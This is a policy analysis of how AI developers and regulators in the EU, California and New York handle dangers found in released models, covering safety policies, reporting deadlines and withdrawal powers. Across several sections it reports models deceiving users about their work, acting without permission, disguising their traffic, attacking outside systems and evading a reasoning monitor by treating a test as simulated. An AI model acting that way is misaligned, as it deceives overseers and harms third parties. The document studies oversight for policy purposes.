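Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risk from its models. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of one such risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because it was less certain how its models would behave in cybersecurity work, according to Internet Info Agency's *Anthropic Risk Report Reveals Claude Agents Evading Oversight, Deceiving, and Attacking Peers* (2026). On 20 October METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

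METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

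This kind of assurance becomes outdated as models improve. If the risk is low because a model lacks the ability to do great harm, each more capable model needs a new assessment, even if it behaves the same as the last one. And if the developer's methods might miss a rise in risk, not detecting one is only weak evidence that the risk is still low.

Anthropic's own findings support METR's doubts. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it had usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests. When it tried new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact, they caught the other incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, which involved Mythos 5. The monitor missed it because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

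### Rules that depend on the developer noticing

Many possible rules would require a developer to act once it knows of a danger, for instance by reporting an incident within a set number of days. If those days were counted from discovery, Anthropic's reporting period for a false tip sent on 18 July would have started on 28 September. A company could therefore comply and still leave the affected people uninformed for months.

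A rule based on the number of incidents found can also penalise the developer that looks hardest. Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents a year. One checks 5% of its transcripts and recognises half of the incidents in them, so it finds one on average. The other checks all of its transcripts and recognises 90%, so it finds 36. If models were restricted after five known incidents, only the second developer's model would be restricted, although the two are equally dangerous.

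A better rule would therefore set requirements for the search itself, such as which tests and uses a developer must monitor, how soon someone must review an alert, and what share of known failures the monitoring must catch. An outsider could measure that share by planting realistic examples of misconduct in the records without telling the monitoring team which ones they are. The examples should include transcripts in which the model argues convincingly that it is doing nothing wrong, since such arguments defeated Anthropic's monitor.

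Someone also needs the authority to act on what the monitoring finds. OpenAI's tools raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and staff let the test continue. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms. After a serious alert, a developer could require a second person from outside the team running the test to approve any decision to continue.

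Outsiders can notice some failures sooner if they know whom to contact. Developers could attach their name and a contact address to the web traffic from their tests, hidden from the model so that the test stays realistic. The Philadelphia police could then have traced the tip in July. This would help less with a model that disguises the source of its traffic, as Mythos 5 did at AISI.

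## What developers' own safety policies say about models already released

A developer that finds a danger in a model it has already released has to decide what to restrict, how fast, and on whose authority. The largest developers publish safety policies, but most of the firm promises in them concern whether to release a model. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote a plan for what to do after release, at a time when very little public work on the subject existed.

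### A plan borrowed from cybersecurity

The plan follows the way security teams handle break-ins, and has four stages:

- **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets the evidence that would trigger each response and decides who may act. It also reserves the right to restrict the model in its contracts, and helps customers such as emergency services to arrange a fallback.
- **Monitoring and analysis.** It keeps testing the released model, watches how people use it, and separates real incidents from false alarms.
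- **Execution.** It contains the harm, for instance by closing an account, then fixes the cause. Meanwhile it alerts the government and any other developers whose models may have the same fault.
- **Recovery and follow-up.** It tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, decides whether to restore service, and finds out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

During execution the developer can choose from five kinds of response, and can combine them.

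| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block known abusers, or serve only an approved list of customers |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts each user can send per hour |
| Limits on features | Filter out answers that contain malware or the genome of a virus |
| Limits on uses | Ban the model from high-stakes work, or cut it off from the web |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, along with earlier versions if they may share the fault |

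Developers have since used most of these measures. Mythos 5 returned first to an approved list of American organisations, and Fable 5 returned with an extra filter. OpenAI paused internal tool use for its most capable models in September 2026. The GPT-4o rollback and the Fable 5 suspension were both shutdowns. Caps on frequency don't seem to have been used in any of these cases, perhaps because they do little when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

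The proposal's ideas about triggers and authority have had less success. In one of its imagined incidents, a model hijacks other customers' requests in the middle of the night to get more computing power. Once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, the service automatically shuts out all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has found signs of a hack but not its source. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and turns the model off completely. OpenAI's on-call staff, by contrast, let a hacking test continue after a real alert in June 2026.

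### How Anthropic's commitment changed

Anthropic once committed, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), to withdrawing a model if it could not quickly put adequate protections in place. The policy set required protections for each dangerous level of ability. If a model turned out to need protections that Anthropic could not add immediately, the company would first try quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one until the full protections were ready. Anthropic expected this to happen rarely, since substitutes would usually be available.

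Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, does not include that commitment. The table compares the two versions. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside management that helps choose the company's board.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
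|---|---|---|
| New tests | Existing models as needed, with a fuller assessment once six months of new techniques have accumulated | Test results for every public model in a regular Risk Report |
| Deadline | Ideally about a month for the fuller assessment, and "promptly" for interim protection | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Interim measures | Block answers, use a weaker model for the dangerous subject, or make monitoring more sensitive | Keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as now |
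| Withdrawal | Required if interim measures are not enough | No stated trigger |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Trust if the case leans heavily on the risk from rivals' models |
| Who is told | Board and Trust | Board, Trust, at least 200 employees, and the public in a redacted version |

The newer policy does more to make Anthropic disclose a danger than to make it act on one. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it, which gives outsiders such as METR something to criticise. But if Anthropic concludes that a public model is more dangerous than it thought, the policy doesn't require any particular response. The policy also sets a deadline only for internal models. If Anthropic finds that one poses much greater risks of certain kinds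 than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. For a model that is already public, the analysis could wait for the next regular report.

Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic says it changed this because of a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on with weak protections, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It now makes its firmest promises to delay only for when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its close competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk.

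This is a serious argument about whether to stop developing AI, but it is less convincing as a reason to drop the withdrawal clause. Under the old clause, Anthropic would have temporarily replaced one model with a weaker one and could have continued its research. It would have lost revenue and some customers, which matters, but it would not have had to stop competing. The argument does apply if attackers can switch to a rival's equally capable model, because withdrawal then costs Anthropic money without making anyone safer.

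Opinions of the rewrite differ. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, judged it better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it would not follow in practice, but warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the move from unconditional to conditional promises "massive" and argued that the earlier text had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause.

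Anthropic can still withdraw a model at any time. Its current policy says the company would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment in situations the policy does not list, and Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it added this point for clarity. But every company is free to do this, so the statement contains no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

Developers can miss or loosen even precise commitments. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy allowed six months. The company said the change would prevent rushed testing. That is a fair reason, but a longer interval also gives a released model more time to become dangerous unnoticed.

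### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In these areas, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision. OpenAI can reopen an assessment when new data appears, which is how a released model would come back under review, but this is much weaker than a duty to restrict the model during that review.

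According to Fortune (2025), the framework also says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore both made part of their caution depend on what their competitors do. If several companies do this, one careless release could lower the standard at all of them.

Some outsiders count on developers being able to withdraw a model after release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, described biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that OpenAI runs itself, partly because the company could "undeploy" them after clear misuse. The author expected small-scale misuse to come first and serve as a warning. That reasoning depends on OpenAI noticing the warning and acting on it, and the author found it very unclear what level of assurance the company's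 safeguards had to provide.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It is also uncertain who at OpenAI does this work, because the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

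Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also puts its main checkpoint before launch. When a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, the company must approve a safety case before releasing the model, and it updates that case after release as red-teaming and new threats require. If the model poses an unmitigated material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities.

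xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is more direct about shutdown. It describes turning a system off temporarily if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. But a clause like this works only if warnings reach somebody who can use it. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report two months later got only an automated reply.

All these policies concentrate on catastrophic risks. They would barely have applied to GPT-4o's flattery or the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so developers handled the most ordinary failures of 2025 and 2026 largely outside them. The policies are also vague about what counts as safe enough. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in established risk management, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk. A developer that waits until a popular model has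 problems will be choosing its criteria when it has the most to lose from strict ones.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to stop

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less lazy, but it had become worse in two other ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

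These faults may be connected. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist on difficult tasks. The long-running model that OpenAI paused earlier in the year had a similar problem.

OpenAI held off on releasing a new model that it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. After the GPT-4o episode, the company had promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, and it apparently kept that promise in this case.

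The word "regressed" suggests that OpenAI compared the model with an earlier one, and a model can fail that comparison much more easily than it can be proven harmful. It is easier for a company to be that strict before launch. No customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so cancelling meant a delay and the loss of the money spent on training. If OpenAI had found the same faults a month after launch, withdrawing the model would have meant moving customers back to the older one, breaking some of their software and explaining why its tests had missed the problem. It would probably have tried retraining or extra monitoring first.

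O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as customers built them into their products.

### Models that anyone can download

None of the five responses works well once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can stop offering the file and release a safer version, but it cannot delete copies people have already downloaded or make them install an update. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their plan for this reason. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that a model with public weights might never pass its tests against misuse, because users can fine-tune it.

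DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1-0528 model in May 2025. That autumn CAISI reported that, with a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested. CAISI had been asked to assess a foreign competitor, so its choice of tests deserves some scrutiny, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Because the model's weights are public, DeepSeek could fix the weakness only in later releases.

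Before releasing a model, some developers test the most dangerous version that somebody else could make from it. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They gave it a web browser and rewarded it for solving tasks related to biological threats, and separately trained it on capture-the-flag hacking exercises. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other downloadable models. OpenAI treated these results as part of the case for release.

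This test is much more relevant than checking whether the original model refuses, since an attacker would remove the refusals first. But it measures what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2025, and people can keep improving a downloaded model for years with better training methods and tools. A developer that cannot correct a mistake later should therefore leave a wider margin below the danger threshold than it would for a model it runs itself.

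Cloud companies could partly substitute for a recall. Most large-scale AI services run in their data centres, so they could help find whoever is running a dangerous model and turn it off. This would not stop people who run the model on their own hardware, and a few of them may be enough to cause serious harm. A downloadable model can also make other models more dangerous. In another of the proposal's scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to work out how to get past a stronger model's filters, and the stronger model's developer has to take it off the market.

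### Will a company withdraw a profitable model?

One objection to these policies is that a company will not withdraw a product that makes money. O'Brien and colleagues write that withdrawal can lose a company revenue, drive customers permanently to competitors, damage its reputation when other people's software breaks, and expose it to legal claims if its contracts did not allow for withdrawal. Careful companies therefore lose customers to careless ones. Each company also judges the evidence itself, and can usually find an honest expert who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

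Companies also have reasons to act. A disaster would cost far more than a few weeks of sales, and customers may trust a supplier more if it admits a fault early and offers a replacement. Lawsuits add pressure, and families have sued OpenAI over deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT. But lawsuits are slow, and a company has less reason to fear them if it expects no one to trace the harm back to it. A family can show a court what a chatbot told their relative, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

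OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, paused a model its own researchers valued, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, all without being ordered to. In each case, though, it had an earlier version to offer or no outside customers to lose. When paying customers protested against the removal of the established GPT-4o, OpenAI restored the model within days, despite its sycophancy. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline only under a government order, although it had a reasonable argument that the jailbreak was minor. These cases suggest that developers will stop a model when they have little to lose, but none involves a developer choosing to withdraw an established, profitable model because it was dangerous.

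Making withdrawal cheaper would therefore help more than asking companies to be braver. Contracts can allow the developer to restrict a model in an emergency and require customers in critical services to keep a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that developers could pool part of their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, so that a company that has to withdraw a model recovers some of its money. The club would need strict rules for membership and payment so that careful developers don't end up paying for careless ones.

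## What European and American law requires after release

Anthropic's safety policy no longer includes a promise to withdraw a model that proves too dangerous, but the company has made a similar promise to the European Union by signing the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Mistral also signed (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). American law has no equivalent. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report certain incidents, but neither state can order a developer to take a model off the market.

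### How the European Code makes a release conditional

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on sale. Article 55 requires these developers to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Code is a voluntary way of meeting these duties. Meta did not sign it but must still obey the Act, and the European Commission has told companies that did not sign to expect more requests for information.

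In the EU, the developer decides whether a model's risk is acceptable and doesn't need official approval before putting it on sale. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Code's safety chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets conditions on the developer's decision.

The Code first requires the developer to write down how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). For the gravest risks, the developer must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may understate an ability, the model may improve after the test, and users may get past the safeguards. For example, if a model completes 40% of a set of simulated network attacks and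 the developer considers 60% too dangerous, the developer would have to ask whether better tools could raise the model's score to 60%. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure.

Before release, the developer explains in a Model Report why the risk is acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). For a model like Claude Fable 5, whose release depended on classifiers that block cyberattacks, the list might include these:

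- somebody finds a universal jailbreak of the classifiers
- a jailbroken copy exploits a software flaw that weaker models cannot
- attackers are found using the model against real targets

A list like this settles in advance which discoveries matter, while the developer still has little to lose by being strict.

After release, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined" (Measure 7.6). This can happen when one of the listed conditions comes true, when customers connect the model to new tools, or when new evidence shows that the original tests were inaccurate. A serious incident also counts, as does a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Either can involve another company's model if it is similar enough, so Anthropic might have to reassess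 one of its models because of an accident at OpenAI.

The update requires a full new risk assessment. If the developer concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risk again. A good test result therefore justifies the release only while the developer has reason to believe it. These requirements are much firmer than most developers' own policies.

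The Code is less clear about whether sales may continue during the reassessment. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If it discovers a danger in a model already on sale, it must finish "within a reasonable amount of time", and no measure expressly requires it to suspend sales in the meantime. A strict reader could argue that a developer whose justification no longer holds has no valid decision to rely on. The developer could reply that its old decision stands until it makes a new one. On the developer's reading, sales may continue for a month or more, because the Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations.

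### The European reporting deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets four deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
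| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer first reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer can't wait until it understands everything, because it may list the missing facts in its first report. It then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

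A developer that never looks for incidents will rarely trigger a reporting deadline. To prevent this, the Code requires developers to monitor their models after release and to check outside sources, such as police and media reports. But it mostly gives examples of monitoring methods, and sets no minimum share of incidents that a developer must find.

The AI Act is vaguer than the Code. It requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights rules, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. Signatories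 of the Code have promised to report a serious break-in within five days, but the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so it is less certain that a company that hasn't signed would have to report one.

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 have already tested these definitions. The company told the AI Office about its models' breach of Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. In May, OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on that attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

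### What the Commission can order

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act and test a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be €600 million.

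Read literally, the European Commission's *Article 93* sets a looser condition for recalling a model than for asking its developer to add a filter. Before asking a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The article does not repeat this condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still want strong evidence for a recall, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

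The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer to fix the problem. If the offer is good enough, the Commission can make it binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding against them. This suits cases where the developer already has a repair in mind, because the Commission can hold it to a specific promise without winning a long dispute.

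Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on market surveillance. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, but in urgent cases the Commission could, in principle, act without waiting.

Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act, according to Wilson Sonsini. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT well before that deadline. A recall would do little about models with public weights.

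### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission started with requests for information, and sent the first formal ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. By 6 December, the Commission had not announced any measure under Article 93.

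On 11 September, after more reports of what OpenAI's agents had done, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

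OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

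After four months, the Commission was still collecting information, whereas the US government restricted Fable 5 within about a day of hearing about the jailbreak. The comparison is a little unfair, because the summer's break-ins were over and both companies had already changed their tests. The Commission's slowness is also partly deliberate, since the AI Office regards informal compliance talks as a "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. But these cases don't show that the AI Office could act within days if it needed to.

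Staffing may also be a problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began, though the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100. A small unit can send letters to many companies, but it will struggle to test several frontier models at once. If the Commission couldn't support a recall with its own tests, the recall would be hard to defend in court.

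The Commission also faces a dispute about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers told reporters that it may not, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly.

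The exemption matters much less for a danger in a model that customers already use. A developer could still try to treat the discovery as a research result, especially if its own staff found the danger with the safeguards turned off. That argument would be weak if the public version had the same ability behind a filter, because the Code expressly includes versions with few or no safeguards in the assessment of a model's risk.

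### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
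- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen without harm to people or property. It could cover a model that hides its actions from a monitor during ordinary work. It would not cover the model that OpenAI paused in 2026 if that model openly told the user it was working around a security check, as it did in the incident OpenAI described.

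A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

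Information doesn't count towards a catastrophic risk if people can already get it in similar form from a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one, which was Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send confidential reports through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally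 every three months.

SB 53 does not allow California to recall or suspend a model, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. This gives the state an indirect way to enforce a withdrawal if the framework clearly promises to take down a model under certain conditions. But it also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, and $1 million is small compared with the revenue from a popular model.

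New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's and removed the ban, which was the provision closest to a power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

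### Federal rules and proposals

The president's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of new models. It did not require developers to report dangers they discover later, and a president generally needs a law from Congress to impose such a duty on private companies. That may be why officials used export controls to restrict Fable 5 ten days after the order.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of the most advanced AI systems join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Developers that took part could still release a system that did badly in the tests, unless Congress later adopted the stricter permanent rules that the department would have to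 propose.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part to make it more precise. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

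The draft would still give the government an explicit power to stop a model, which it now lacks. It would also prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 order, in which officials acted first and Anthropic had to negotiate afterwards. But Anthropic would be subject to this law, and any company that sells a powerful model benefits from a test that is hard for the government to meet.

### One discovery under each set of rules

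Suppose a researcher privately shows a developer that a model it has been selling for three months can guide someone with modest skills through breaking into a business network. The required evaluations missed this ability. The developer confirms the finding, and as far as anyone knows, no attacker has used the model this way.

| Rules | Whom must the developer tell? | By when? | Who can stop the model? |
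|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | The AI Office, in an updated Model Report | Within five business days of approving the update, which it must finish in a "reasonable" time | The developer, which must act if the risk is unacceptable, or the Commission under Article 93 |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody | No deadline | Only the developer |
| New York, RAISE Act from 2027 | Probably nobody | No deadline | Only the developer |
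| Federal rules today | Nobody | No deadline | The developer, or possibly the Commerce Department through export controls |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not clear from press reports | Not clear from press reports | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |

None of the EU's incident deadlines applies, because no incident has happened. The developer still has to reassess the model, because the finding shows that its earlier assessment was wrong about cyberattacks, one of the four risks every signatory must examine. If the developer spent 20 business days on new tests and sent its report five business days later, the AI Office would receive it about five weeks after the discovery. Analysing the results and getting the report approved could delay it further. The Commission could act sooner if it knew about the problem, perhaps because the researcher used the AI Office's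 new complaint tool.

Even an attack might not trigger a report in California. If a criminal used the model to break into a hospital and the attack killed one patient, the death toll would be far below the law's threshold of 50. The attack would probably also fall outside SB 53's cyberattack provision, because a human directed it. Under the EU Code, the developer would have five days to report the breach and ten to report the death, or only two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation.

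Using export controls would again depend on a broad reading of a law Congress wrote for other purposes. Anthropic's draft would give the government clearer authority, but the government might well lose. It could prove that the model was able to help an attacker, but would have trouble proving that a catastrophe was imminent when it knew of no attacker or target.

All these rules therefore leave the first decision to the developer. Only the EU Code specifies which questions the developer must answer and requires it to share the answers with a regulator. A signatory could still decide that the risk remained acceptable and leave the model on sale. The Commission would then have to find out why and argue against the decision.

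### Should the law make withdrawal difficult?

A high legal bar protects companies from weak evidence. A jailbreak can look alarming to an official who has not seen what other models can do. An independent judge can ask how the model compares with others before the company loses its product. A hearing also produces written reasons, so the developer knows what to fix. Anthropic complained that it received no such details in June.

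Customers such as hospitals, software companies and security teams also have an interest in this, because they may depend on a model that a regulator can remove overnight. Cornelißen advises companies in the EU to record the loss of a model as a separate project risk and to build their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting. That is good advice, but a different model may give different answers, so in critical work somebody has to test it first.

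A government could also abuse a power to withdraw models, using it to punish a company that had refused a military contract or to help a domestic competitor. It wouldn't need to issue an order, because a company that knows officials can shut down its main product may give in to demands that have nothing to do with safety. Such threats are less credible if the government must first persuade a court.

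One argument for a low bar for intervention is that the developer holds the evidence, including the usage records, the version of the model without safeguards and the results of its own tests. If the government has to prove the danger before it can intervene, the developer has little reason to help. The Commission's power to demand documents and test a model reduces this problem, but attackers can use the model while the Commission collects and checks the evidence.

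The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft raises the bar still higher. To show that a catastrophe is imminent, officials would need to know something about the attackers as well as the model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a court that read the word strictly might leave it on sale until the police discovered a plot, by which time the plotters might already have the instructions.

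The main argument for the Fable 5 order also supports a low bar, since officials can lift a suspension but nobody can recall attack code. The argument is strongest for short suspensions and for dangers that could cause severe harm. It is much weaker for a permanent withdrawal, which can destroy a business, or for a fault like flattery, which the developer can usually fix before most of the harm occurs.

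The law could require less evidence for a short suspension than for a lasting withdrawal. American federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A law on AI models could let a regulator suspend a model for a similar period once tests had confirmed a dangerous ability and a way past the safeguards, even if there was no known attack. To keep the model off the market for longer, the regulator would have to convince a court with fuller evidence, and the developer would have to hand over the records and model access needed to produce it.

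An automatic end date would have drawbacks. Two weeks may be too short to build and properly test a classifier, so regulators would often ask for more time. They might also issue one short order after another, unless the law required new evidence each time. But an end date would pressure officials to explain themselves, and Article 93 does not contain one. If the Commission restricted a model, the developer could not tell from the article when the restriction would end or what it had to show to get it lifted.

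## Drug safety monitoring and the withdrawal of Vioxx

Drug regulators have dealt for decades with medicines that pass their tests and later prove dangerous. Their best-known failure is Vioxx, a painkiller that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in May 1999. Within about a year, a large trial recorded five times as many heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx as in those taking an older drug, but Vioxx stayed on sale until its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004. Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in 2007, and some researchers now want a similar system for AI.

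### What approval trials miss

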